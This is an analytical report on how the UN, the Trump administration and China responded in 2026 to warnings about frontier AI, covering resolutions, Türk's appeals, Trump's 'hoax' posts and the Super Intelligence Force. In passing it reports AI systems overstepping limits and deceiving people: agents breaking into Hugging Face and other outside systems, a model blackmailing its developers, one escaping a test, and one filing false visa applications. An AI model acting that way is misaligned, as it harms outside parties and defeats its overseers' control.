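Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that the American resolution had more than 120 co-sponsors. In the resolution, the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. Both governments had therefore accepted a kind of red line two and a half years before Türk asked for more. But it was very general, and the Assembly appointed nobody to decide which systems crossed it.

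The American position changed with the administration. At the Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation and encourages centralization, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. The US government had dismissed existential risk at the UN almost a year before Trump called such fears a hoax.

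Kratsios's argument is somewhat persuasive against a world regulator, which could misuse its power or stop a useful technology from developing, but much less so against what Türk asked for. Türk mostly wanted the United States and China to supervise their own companies, which would not centralize any power at the UN. Only the red lines would need international agreement, and governments can agree on those without handing control to anyone.

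China's speaker in the same debate, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, urged governments to reach a consensus on AI governance and to steer the technology towards inclusiveness. This sounds much closer to Türk's aims, but a government can support both goals without accepting any limit on what DeepSeek or Moonshot may build.

The United States and China voted differently in February 2026, when the Assembly was asked to approve the panel's 40 members, whom Guterres had chosen and who included two Americans and two Chinese. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. China voted in favour, as did Russia and many American allies in Europe and Asia. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The objection is odd because the panel can only review research, though Washington may have worried about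 what it would lead to.

China's support was real, but it required little of Beijing because the panel cannot inspect Chinese labs or tell the government what to do. The UN also suits China because every state has one vote and Beijing is good at assembling large groups of developing countries. In July 2026, for example, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke for 65 countries on using AI to make societies more accessible to disabled and older people, according to Business Today's *China Tells UN AI Access Should Be For All* (2026). Beijing was also promoting its own separate AI organization.

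Guterres told the July Dialogue that 193 nations were stepping through the door "together", although the United States had voted against the scientific panel in February. Neither his published remarks nor Johnson's article records what the American and Chinese delegations said at the meeting, so the February vote is better evidence of their positions.

### The dispute over Türk's second term

Guterres proposed in July 2026 that Türk should serve another four years from 12 October. The United States first asked the General Assembly to postpone the decision, because states had had too little time to consider it. The Assembly refused by 63 votes to 27, with 47 abstentions. Russia then proposed extending Türk's term only to the end of the year, so that the next Secretary-General could choose a successor. The Assembly rejected this by 71 votes to 19, with 52 abstentions, according to the United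 Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights*. The 71 votes against Russia's proposal were a large majority of the yes and no votes but well under half of the Assembly's 193 members, though Reuters, in the report carried by Al-Monitor (2026), described them as a large majority of the Assembly.

The United States voted no in the final vote, as did Argentina, Burkina Faso, Israel, Mali, Nicaragua, Niger, North Korea, Russia, and Trinidad and Tobago. China did not vote no, even though Türk had often criticised its treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans.

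The American delegate called the reappointment "classic UN cronyism" and said there would be consequences. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the United States also threatened to reassess its participation and funding, and complained that Türk lectured "free, sovereign democracies like the United States". The complaint about procedure had some basis, because Guterres, whose own term was about to end, had put Türk forward without an open competition. Ecuador, Iran and Paraguay also regretted the haste, and Peru abstained because the decision might constrain the next Secretary-General.

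None of these objections concerned AI, and the vote took place before Türk's warnings. The United States was also voting against many other UN measures. At the same meeting it cast the only vote against a resolution on the role of parliaments in social development, which passed by 167 to 1, and it joined Israel in opposing a text on a "culture of peace", which passed by 169 to 2. An American "no" at the UN in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about any one subject. But the dispute did affect Türk's chances of being heard, because the Trump administration was one of the two governments he most needed to persuade, and it had voted about seven weeks earlier to deny him a second term.

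The charge of cronyism may also have been convenient. Louis Charbonneau of Human Rights Watch named the United States, China and Russia as powerful countries that try to "undermine and defund" UN human rights bodies. On this view, Washington and Beijing both wanted less scrutiny from Türk's office and differed mainly in how openly they fought it.

### Each country's standing in the Council

China was one of the Council's 47 members in September 2026 and could vote on its resolutions. It had to leave at the end of the year, at least temporarily, because its second consecutive three-year term was ending and the rules do not allow a third in a row.

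The United States was not a member of the Council. The Trump administration had disengaged from it in 2025, accusing it of bias against Israel, GDN Online reported. Trump had previously withdrawn the country in 2018. The United States had also refused to take part in the review of its human rights record that every UN member undergoes every few years. The International Service for Human Rights, a Geneva organization that supports campaigners, named the United States and Nicaragua as persistent non-cooperators and asked for a Council debate on both.

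States outside the Council may still attend as observers and speak, so an American diplomat could have answered Türk there without the United States changing its policy on membership.

### Did either country reply to Türk?

The Council debated Türk's speech on 8 September, the day after he gave it. In the machine-made transcript, United Nations' *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026), China's delegate, Mu Jianfeng, says China "has taken note" of Türk's update. Mu then defends China's record in Xinjiang and Tibet, accuses Britain and France of human rights violations, and asks other countries to stop interfering in the affairs of developing ones. He does not mention AI. The United States is not on the speaker lists for that meeting or for the continuation of the debate.

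China's silence on AI doesn't prove much. Delegates had very little time, and Britain had just criticised Beijing over Xinjiang and Tibet, so it is not surprising that Mu chose to answer that criticism. But other governments still raised AI. Brazil objected that so few companies controlled AI development and asked for stronger rules through the UN. Egypt wanted governance based on international human rights law, and technical help for countries that need it. Angola worried about drones and machines that take decisions in war without meaningful human control. Malawi agreed that AI needs rules, but did not want developing countries left behind.

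None of these countries has a frontier AI lab, so they could support Türk without hurting a domestic AI industry. They took up the parts of his warning that affected them most. The United States and China, the two countries that could have acted on the rest, said nothing about it in the debate.

Neither country's mission in Geneva is known to have replied directly and publicly to Türk's letter of 14 September. China's foreign ministry made its charge of fearmongering in response to Amodei's essay, not to the letter. Missions sometimes answer UN officials privately, so either country may have replied that way.

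China did hold an event about AI and human rights in Geneva two days after the letter, though the event must have been planned well before Türk wrote. Nearly 100 people took part, including representatives of more than 20 countries. Xinhua's *China hosts event themed "AI empowering human rights development" in Geneva* (2026) describes talks about assistive devices for disabled people and AI in disaster relief. Liu Zhenzhong, from a Chinese NGO network that co-hosted the event, called AI a double-edged sword with potential governance risks. Wang Nian, the Chinese diplomat who spoke, presented AI as a way to support human rights, especially for disabled people, older people, women and children.

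This was fairly typical of how China presented AI in the Council. It acknowledged risks in general terms but focused mostly on benefits and equal access. It neither dismissed Türk's concerns nor took up his request for monitoring.

A statement on human rights that Jia delivered for 71 countries on 30 September suggests why such monitoring might be difficult for Beijing. Jia argued that each country's own people should assess its human rights situation, and opposed interference in other states' affairs "under the pretext of human rights", according to Xinhua's *China calls for improving global human rights governance* (2026). The statement did not concern AI, but on that principle China would hardly welcome foreign evaluators at DeepSeek. It could still do much of what Türk asked, because he wanted host states to arrange the checks, and a Chinese regulator could run them. Other countries would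 then have to trust the regulator's results. Neither American nor Chinese labs will slow down because of an inspection in the other country that no outsider can confirm.

### What the Council adopted

The Human Rights Council's session ended on 7 October with 37 resolutions, nine of them on serious abuses in particular countries. Bangladesh, with other countries of the Global South, led another titled "Implications of artificial intelligence for the promotion and protection of human rights". The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 reported its adoption on 6 October. In *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, written for the International Commission of Jurists, Velez (2026) calls the resolution the Council's first on the specific impact of AI on human rights.

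The Council had discussed AI before. In 2023 it adopted a resolution calling for transparency about the risks of AI and for "adequate explainability" of AI-assisted decisions, according to eNCA's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*. The resolution was about new digital technologies more generally, so Velez's claim can hold if read narrowly.

According to Velez, the Council insists in the new resolution that technical capacity should not be concentrated among a few actors. The International Service for Human Rights welcomed the resolution's recognition that AI affects economic, social and cultural rights and can damage the environment, but regretted that the Council had not properly addressed AI surveillance or the rights to assemble and form associations. Surveillance had been prominent in Türk's letter three weeks earlier.

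The themes that these two organizations picked out are closer to Türk's complaint about a handful of powerful men than to his warning about humanity's survival, and they point to a different remedy. If the problem is that too few people control AI, the answer is to spread the technology, with more computing power and skilled developers in more countries. But having only a few companies able to build frontier models helps if the danger is that those models may escape control, because outsiders can check six labs much more easily than 60. The two aims are compatible if poorer countries get a say over the frontier labs and access to safe models, but not the means to build frontier models themselves. Many governments would see that arrangement as a way of keeping them dependent.

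On 5 October the Council also adopted, by consensus, a resolution on accessibility that China had proposed on behalf of 47 countries. The resolution mainly concerns disabled and older people, but the Council also uses it to ask all countries to give priority to innovation, inclusiveness, openness, fairness, safety and security in new digital technologies, including AI, according to People's Daily's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026).

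*The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the Swiss government's summary, which describes the whole session as focused on AI and its risks and opportunities. That overstates the focus on AI, because much of the Council's time went to wars and to abuses in particular countries. AI had become a regular subject in Geneva by October 2026, but the Council had no investigators working on it of the kind it sends to look into Sudan or Venezuela.

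### A comparison: autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons show how long it can take to move from a UN warning to a rule. Governments began discussing these weapons in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. Guterres asked for a legally binding ban by 2026. At the July Dialogue, he called the weapons "killer robots" and said international law must prohibit them.

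At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia had also resisted binding rules.

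China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It also defined them so narrowly that the ban would affect very little. Among other things, a weapon had to be impossible to switch off once launched and able to learn beyond what its makers expected, and few armies would want such a weapon. When a General Assembly committee voted in 2023 on a resolution about the dangers of autonomous weapons, the United States voted in favour and China abstained. But the conference in Geneva works by consensus, and neither country blocked its decision to start drafting.

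Frontier AI is in some ways harder to regulate by treaty than weapons are. States can order their armies to obey a rule, but private companies build the frontier models. Lawyers writing rules for weapons can also start from the existing laws of war, while no comparable body of law covers which capabilities an AI model is allowed to have. However, limits on frontier AI may be easier to check, because there are few frontier labs and they need enormous data centres that are difficult to hide. A drone's software can become more autonomous without any visible change to the drone.

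The timetable is the more serious difficulty. If the experts finish on time, they will have a draft on autonomous weapons in late 2028, some 15 years after the talks began, and governments will still have to adopt it. Amodei expected dangerous swarms of agents within a year of his essay if nothing changed, and Coxon wrote of the end of the decade. At the same pace, a treaty on frontier AI would come too late by either estimate. The red lines Türk wanted would have to start as something quicker than a treaty, such as a political commitment between Washington and Beijing that other states could join later.

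## How did the Trump administration answer the fears about AI?

Trump first responded to the industry's warnings on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay. At the Irish Open, a golf tournament at his resort in Doonbeg, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He also blamed unidentified "negative forces" for bringing up "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

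He left open the possibility of rules that day. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, though he gave no examples. The remark got far less attention than what he wrote the next day, but he said much the same in November, so it probably reflects his settled view better.

Trump had been making the argument about China for months. In May he cancelled an Oval Office event for an executive order on AI because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", Newsday reported.

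### The posts of 14 September

On Monday Trump was much harsher. He wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" which pleased only China, ABC News reports. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP story, counts six posts, in which Trump called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and Democrats of stoking the panic.

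Trump's claim of a hoax implied that the people warning about AI were lying, as well as wrong about the danger. But Coxon and Hubinger appear to believe what they say, though both may be badly wrong about the risk. Coxon gave up equity to leave Anthropic, and Hubinger published an estimate that embarrassed his own employer.

The supposed conspiracy also combines two groups with different aims. Many Americans oppose data centres because they worry about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills, while Amodei and Altman run companies that depend on data centres. Some people belong to both groups, but a person can object to a nearby data centre without having any opinion about rogue AI agents.

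Trump gave no evidence for two of his factual claims. He wrote that Xi had "just announced" China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, but did not say where Xi had announced it (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He also wrote that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish sites, but Trump cited no statement from the company about its reasons.

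In *I am the Hoax Buster*, an analysis for Axios, Basu (2026) gives a personal explanation for this anger. Trump had always favoured fast AI development, Basu argues, but he now regarded the boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him a place in history. There were also ordinary financial and electoral reasons. Technology shares fell that Monday because investors feared that a slowdown would reduce spending, and midterm elections were seven weeks away.

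### Did anyone in the administration answer Türk?

Trump's posts appeared on the same day as Türk's open letter but were almost certainly not a reply to it. His targets were American executives, Democrats and opponents of data centres. The Associated Press describes the posts as a response to Amodei, Altman and Musk, and AFP covers the letter and the posts in one article without reporting that Trump mentioned Türk or the UN. No administration official is known to have mentioned Türk either.

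Trump may not have known about the letter. The Associated Press had published a story about his posts by 10:14 a.m. in Washington (4:14 p.m. in Geneva), and his remarks in Ireland came a day before the letter. He could have answered Türk's speech of 7 September on either day, but there is no sign that he did.

Two days later Guterres issued his own warning, the UN's second that week, which CNA covered under the headline *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). The warning followed Trump's posts, but only one side took part in the exchange, so it was not a debate between Trump and the UN.

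Trump's arguments also don't address most of what Türk wanted. Trump argued against slowing down and against rules strict enough to bankrupt companies. Türk had asked for independent checks, reports of serious incidents and due diligence, none of which requires a lab to stop training models. The administration had rejected "centralized control" by international bodies a year earlier, but it never explained publicly why the American government should not adopt these measures itself.

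### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

This was Trump's main argument, and his opponents accept part of it. Amodei, for example, agrees that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But he would give up some of an American lead to make models safe, while Trump wants to keep all of it.

There is a good case for Trump's position, though he did not make it. Nobody can measure the US lead over China precisely, so a government that slows down intending to give up only part of it may lose all of it. If AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, as Amodei says it does, a short delay now could also put the United States much further behind later.

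Trump argued that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, according to Superville and Tang. That is plausible up to a point, because a country that is clearly ahead has more freedom to be careful and more influence over the standards that others adopt. But this freedom helps only if the country is willing to use it eventually, and Trump did not say when the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down.

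"Whoever wins AI wins" also assumes that the winner controls the AI it has built, which Amodei, Coxon and Türk doubt. OpenAI was ahead of nearly everyone in July, and its agents still broke into another company. If a future system escaped and did more damage, it would matter little whether an American or a Chinese lab had built it first.

The argument works best against a slowdown by the United States alone, but Altman had called for international coordination, and Coxon hoped that Chinese researchers, who face the same technical problems, would agree to "mutual slowing". Fear of China is a reason to include China in an agreement, and it justifies rejecting any agreement only if Beijing would refuse to sign or would cheat. Trump offered no evidence of either beyond the announcement he attributed to Xi.

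His claim that China alone was happy about the campaign against AI is partly right. The day before the posts, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order and singled out American models for their hacking abilities. A government with that fear would presumably welcome an American slowdown, but it would probably also want some restraint on AI. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) lists China with Europe among those calling for guardrails.

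### Is a strong president guardrail enough?

Trump wrote that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". As evidence, he said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk.

The executive branch can act faster than Congress, where even narrow bills on AI have repeatedly failed. In an emergency, a president who is willing to ban a model within days may be more useful than a law that takes three years to pass. But the argument for relying on a strong president contradicts the claim that the danger is a hoax, because a strong president is needed only if AI could do something terrible.

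A president also has to know that something is wrong. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made its public disclosure more than three weeks after its first internal alarm. Even a strong president could not have helped during those weeks unless someone in the company had told the government. Reporting requirements and outside evaluators would therefore make a strong president more effective, and Trump's officials began to build a reporting system a month later.

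The other weakness is that Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Coxon's warning covered the years to the end of the decade. A safeguard that depends on one person's judgement disappears when that person leaves office, and voters can't be sure the next president will be as strong or as smart. Laws remain in force after a president leaves, though they can be bad or out of date.

### Would any industry ask for rules that could ruin it?

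Trump asked when, "in the History of Business," the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." He meant that the executives were either foolish or insincere.

Companies have often asked for regulation. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Smaller rivals opposed it, complaining that restrictions on advertising would protect the market leader. Trump was wrong to suggest that industries never ask for strict rules, but the example supports a better version of his suspicion, that leading companies ask for rules that hurt competitors more than themselves. Karpf had raised the same doubt about Anthropic.

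That version contradicts Trump's, though, because rules that would bankrupt Anthropic cannot also be a way for it to make money. Amodei's plan was hardly ruinous, since companies could keep training and selling models under it.

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, objected on 13 September that Amodei and the other leaders set the pace of development themselves. If they wanted to avoid superintelligence, he wrote, they could agree among themselves not to build it.

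Sacks is right that nobody forces a lab to train a stronger model, but a private promise not to do so faces the same problem of trust that led lab employees to turn to Washington in July. It may also break competition law, which restricts agreements between companies to limit what they produce. Sacks's challenge is fairer as a test of sincerity, because some steps demand little of a lab and need no agreement. Anthropic took one such step when it promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did.

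None of this settles whether the warnings are true. A company can have selfish reasons for saying something accurate.

### The comparison with climate change

Trump called the fear of AI "even wilder" than "the Global Warming Scam" and the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. He added that the people now asking for guardrails had also warned about the climate.

He chose a poor example. Scientists have measured the warming of the world for well over a century, and the evidence that human activity is the main cause is overwhelming. If the warnings about AI did resemble those about the climate, governments should take them seriously.

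A more careful sceptic could distinguish the AI forecast from climate science. Climate scientists can test their physical models against long records of past temperatures, while Hubinger's figure of more than 10% rests on judgement alone. Somebody can accept climate science and still think a forecast of human extinction from AI within ten years is close to guesswork.

But the sceptic would then have to address the evidence that does exist, including the Hugging Face break-in and the tests in which models deceived people. Trump discussed none of it. He instead described robots "marching into our Cities", which neither Amodei nor Türk had predicted. Amodei forecast hijacked computers, and Türk wrote about agents that paralyse vital services.

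### Jensen Huang's support

On the afternoon of 14 September, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He said the opposition to AI was "playing right into the hands" of people who didn't want it to happen, who might be politicians or China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that Huang agreed and said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue.

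Huang's view was more moderate than the call suggested. He rejected predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science", but he did not call them a hoax or accuse anyone of treason for making them. He praised Coxon for "great courage" and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He also thought labs should slow down or pause "if they feel that their company is out of control".

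That condition puts Huang close to Amodei, who thinks it has nearly been met. But Huang would leave the decision to each company, and a company that has lost control of its agents may be slow to notice or reluctant to admit it.

Huang also had a lot of money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that most frontier models run on, and its shares fell 3.4% that day on fears that AI companies would spend less. The week before, he had suggested that people who raise alarms about AI and cybersecurity may be doing so to win business: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". By the same reasoning, a chip seller may play down the alarms to protect its sales. Huang knows the hardware better than almost anyone, but his endorsement added little independent evidence to Trump's case.

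### What other officials said

No senior official contradicted Trump openly. Several had sounded less dismissive on the Sunday, before the posts appeared. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told CNN that he expected officials responsible for cyber, science and technology policy to meet that week to discuss next steps. He thought Trump also wanted to hear from worried members of Congress.

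Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, is not a member of the administration, but Trump needs him to pass any law. Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", and proposed bringing the industry's leaders together for "one big meeting". He also said there was no need for everybody to panic and, like Trump, warned about losing the edge over China. After the posts, both he and Vice President JD Vance backed Trump, according to Stan. Mild guardrails would be compatible with keeping that edge, but Johnson had not proposed any specific ones.

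Sacks was closer to Trump in seeing a conspiracy. Basu reports that Sacks had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. He and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast had also suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the elections and the growing competition from open-source AI. Donors and campaigners do coordinate on AI safety, as they do on most political subjects, but this doesn't explain why Altman backed Amodei, his fierce competitor, within two days.

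Democrats saw a political opportunity. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, wanted "decisive action now" to slow AI development, and criticised Republicans for sending members home for the rest of September. Barack Obama had urged the party to campaign on AI with a plan covering safety, children and jobs. Neither Jeffries nor Johnson set out what Congress should do.

### What Americans told pollsters

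Most Americans did not share Trump's view of the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), a poll published on 8 October, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties said it was too fast, so Trump was at odds with many of his own voters.

In September, Quinnipiac University asked a question closer to Türk's warning and found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*). In all five surveys the article compares, more people were negative about AI than positive.

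A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could" cause it, so the Quinnipiac result does not mean that 73% of Americans expect it. The AP-NORC question is about speed, not reasons, and someone may want slower AI because of jobs, schools or electricity bills. Neither figure measures how many people would accept a slowdown if it meant losing the lead to China, which was the choice Trump said they faced.

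Even so, the polls make it hard to argue that a small group of conspirators created the worry. They also gave Republicans a practical reason to sound more careful before the elections. We can't tell from the timing alone whether this changed Trump's mind, because he had also met the heads of the AI companies before he next changed his tone.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord, under which the industry would largely police itself. On 4 October he set up a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) explains that he named it the Super Intelligence Force because he was trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". He uses the phrase for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human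 ability.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. The other three officials in charge are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vance and Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

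Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force the job of ensuring that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting the interests of all Americans. It was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day that he had not explained what powers it would have.

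The AI industry may write its own rules under Clayton's supervision. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the Force is to put the accord into practice with six frontier developers, and that Clayton may let them create a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well, because in Trump's first term he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such a body for stockbrokers. That body can fine brokers and expel them from the business because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join. A similar organization for AI would be much weaker without a law requiring membership, since a lab that disliked a ruling could leave.

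The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, in which it has to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes the other early results:

- The Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".
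- Michael will build a system through which labs give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.
- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord.
- The leaders warned AI companies that delays in reporting and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted false visa applications. Such incidents are far less serious than human extinction, but a reporting system should catch them so that labs can learn from them before an agent does something worse.

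The commissioned report could matter more than the rest. Trump's task force was now asking scientists to study "model control," which he had called a hoax a month earlier. It is uncertain how seriously they will study it. If the science advisers are the council that Sacks co-chairs, one of the people responsible for the report had already suggested that the warnings were a psychological operation.

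### Did the policy change, or only the tone?

Trump sounded more relaxed by early November. He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

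The two November statements, which look contradictory, are consistent if by guardrails Trump means voluntary measures, or rules too light to slow anybody down. The accord is an example, since Trump calls it "morally binding" but no court can enforce it. He had objected in May to anything that got in the way of the lead, and had also offered guardrails in Ireland in September, before the posts. Given those remarks, the posts of 14 September look like an outburst that interrupted a fairly steady position, to which he largely returned in November.

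The administration's tone changed much more than its policy. At its first meeting, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited. As of 19 November, Trump still opposed binding regulation that would let the government require a lab to delay a model or admit an outside evaluator.

The administration also began to act differently. In September Trump said that AI needed no control except himself. By mid-October his officials were designing a channel for accident reports and threatening companies that reported late. Türk had asked host states to make companies report serious incidents, and the American government had started on something similar, though it did not mention him or say what would happen to a lab that failed to report. The threat that delay "will not be tolerated" needs a penalty to be credible, and the Force has until February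 to decide whether to set one.

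## Did China play down the danger?

The usual evidence that China played down the danger is a remark by Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, at a regular briefing on 14 September. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder sound global AI governance and serve nobody. He also called AI "a consequential technology for the well-being of all humanity" and urged all parties to develop it openly and inclusively, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

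Guo could have meant fear of AI or fear of China, and he did not distinguish between them. A journalist had asked him about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States, so he was probably complaining about people who stir up fear of China. The Associated Press read it that way, reporting that he considered Amodei's dire warnings about China counterproductive (Associated Press, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development*, 2026). But Xinhua introduced the remark by mentioning Amodei, Altman and Musk's calls for a slowdown, which makes it sound like an answer to them as well.

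He did not say that AI was safe or that talk of extinction was a hoax. He also did not say that China shared the worry about AI escaping human control, though he could have done so while rejecting what Amodei wrote about China. There is no sign that he was answering Türk, whose letter went out the same day.

Five days earlier another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had given the ministry's standard position. A reporter asked about an AI-assisted tool that an American company had built to break into accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. Mao answered that China stands for "preventing the abuse and malicious use of AI", according to the transcript of the 9 September 2026 briefing from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Abuse and malicious use are things people do with AI, but neither of Türk's two examples, a system that escapes its test and one that blackmails its developers, requires a malicious user.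 Chinese officials talked far more about misuse than about loss of control that month.

### The "Cold War playbook"

The *Global Times*, a tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, was blunter than the ministry. In an editorial on 13 September, it described Amodei's essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The tabloid said the essay's real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global AI governance.

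The first accusation is largely accurate. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that Amodei wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, stop smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries. The second is wrong, because Amodei also wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

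The Global Times did not deny the danger in its editorial. It warned that leaving China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The warning makes sense only if people could lose control of AI.

The next day's paper took the risk even more seriously. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) described four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own policy. The reporter wrote that naming a winner in the AI race would clearly not make the shared risks any less real, which is a good reply to Trump's "whoever wins AI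 wins".

The state tabloid also attacked Amodei's motives. Its first article on the essay, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026), quoted an expert who called his language about China "hostile" and "groundless". *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026), a longer piece, followed on 18 September. Its reporters pointed out that the essay appeared the day after news broke of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told them the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. They also quoted David Sacks, a former AI official in the Trump White House, who had made the same argument about motives when he called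 the proposal "regulatory capture". But the reporters granted that there are "legitimate safety concerns".

Liu Dian of Fudan University in Shanghai objected that safety tests and outside audits would cost newcomers more, relative to their size, than they cost the leaders. The objection would apply to Türk's checks as well as to Amodei's. Governments could largely avoid the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, since a company that can afford to train one can afford an audit.

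The best evidence that Chinese state media played down the danger of AI is an editorial from July. It responded to a commentary in *The New York Times*, which had argued that Americans see frontier AI as something like nuclear weapons, while China treats it more like nuclear energy, a "lower-risk technology" to share and sell. *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (Global Times, 2026) called the comparison imprecise but broadly right, and used it to criticise American secrecy. It could also have used the comparison to support outside inspection of AI labs. Reactors can melt down, and most countries that run them accept visits from international inspectors, but no Chinese lab had agreed to anything similar.

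### The state security minister's six risks

The most detailed Chinese warning of the month came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he published an article in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. He urged China to quickly build a system for preventing and controlling AI risks. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA called the article one of Beijing's clearest accounts of how it sees the dangers of AI, and found no sign that Chen had timed it to coincide with the American warnings.

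Chen listed six risks, which the Chinese financial site JRJ sets out at length:

1. **Political security.** "Hostile forces" can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and stir up opposition. By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI can find software flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
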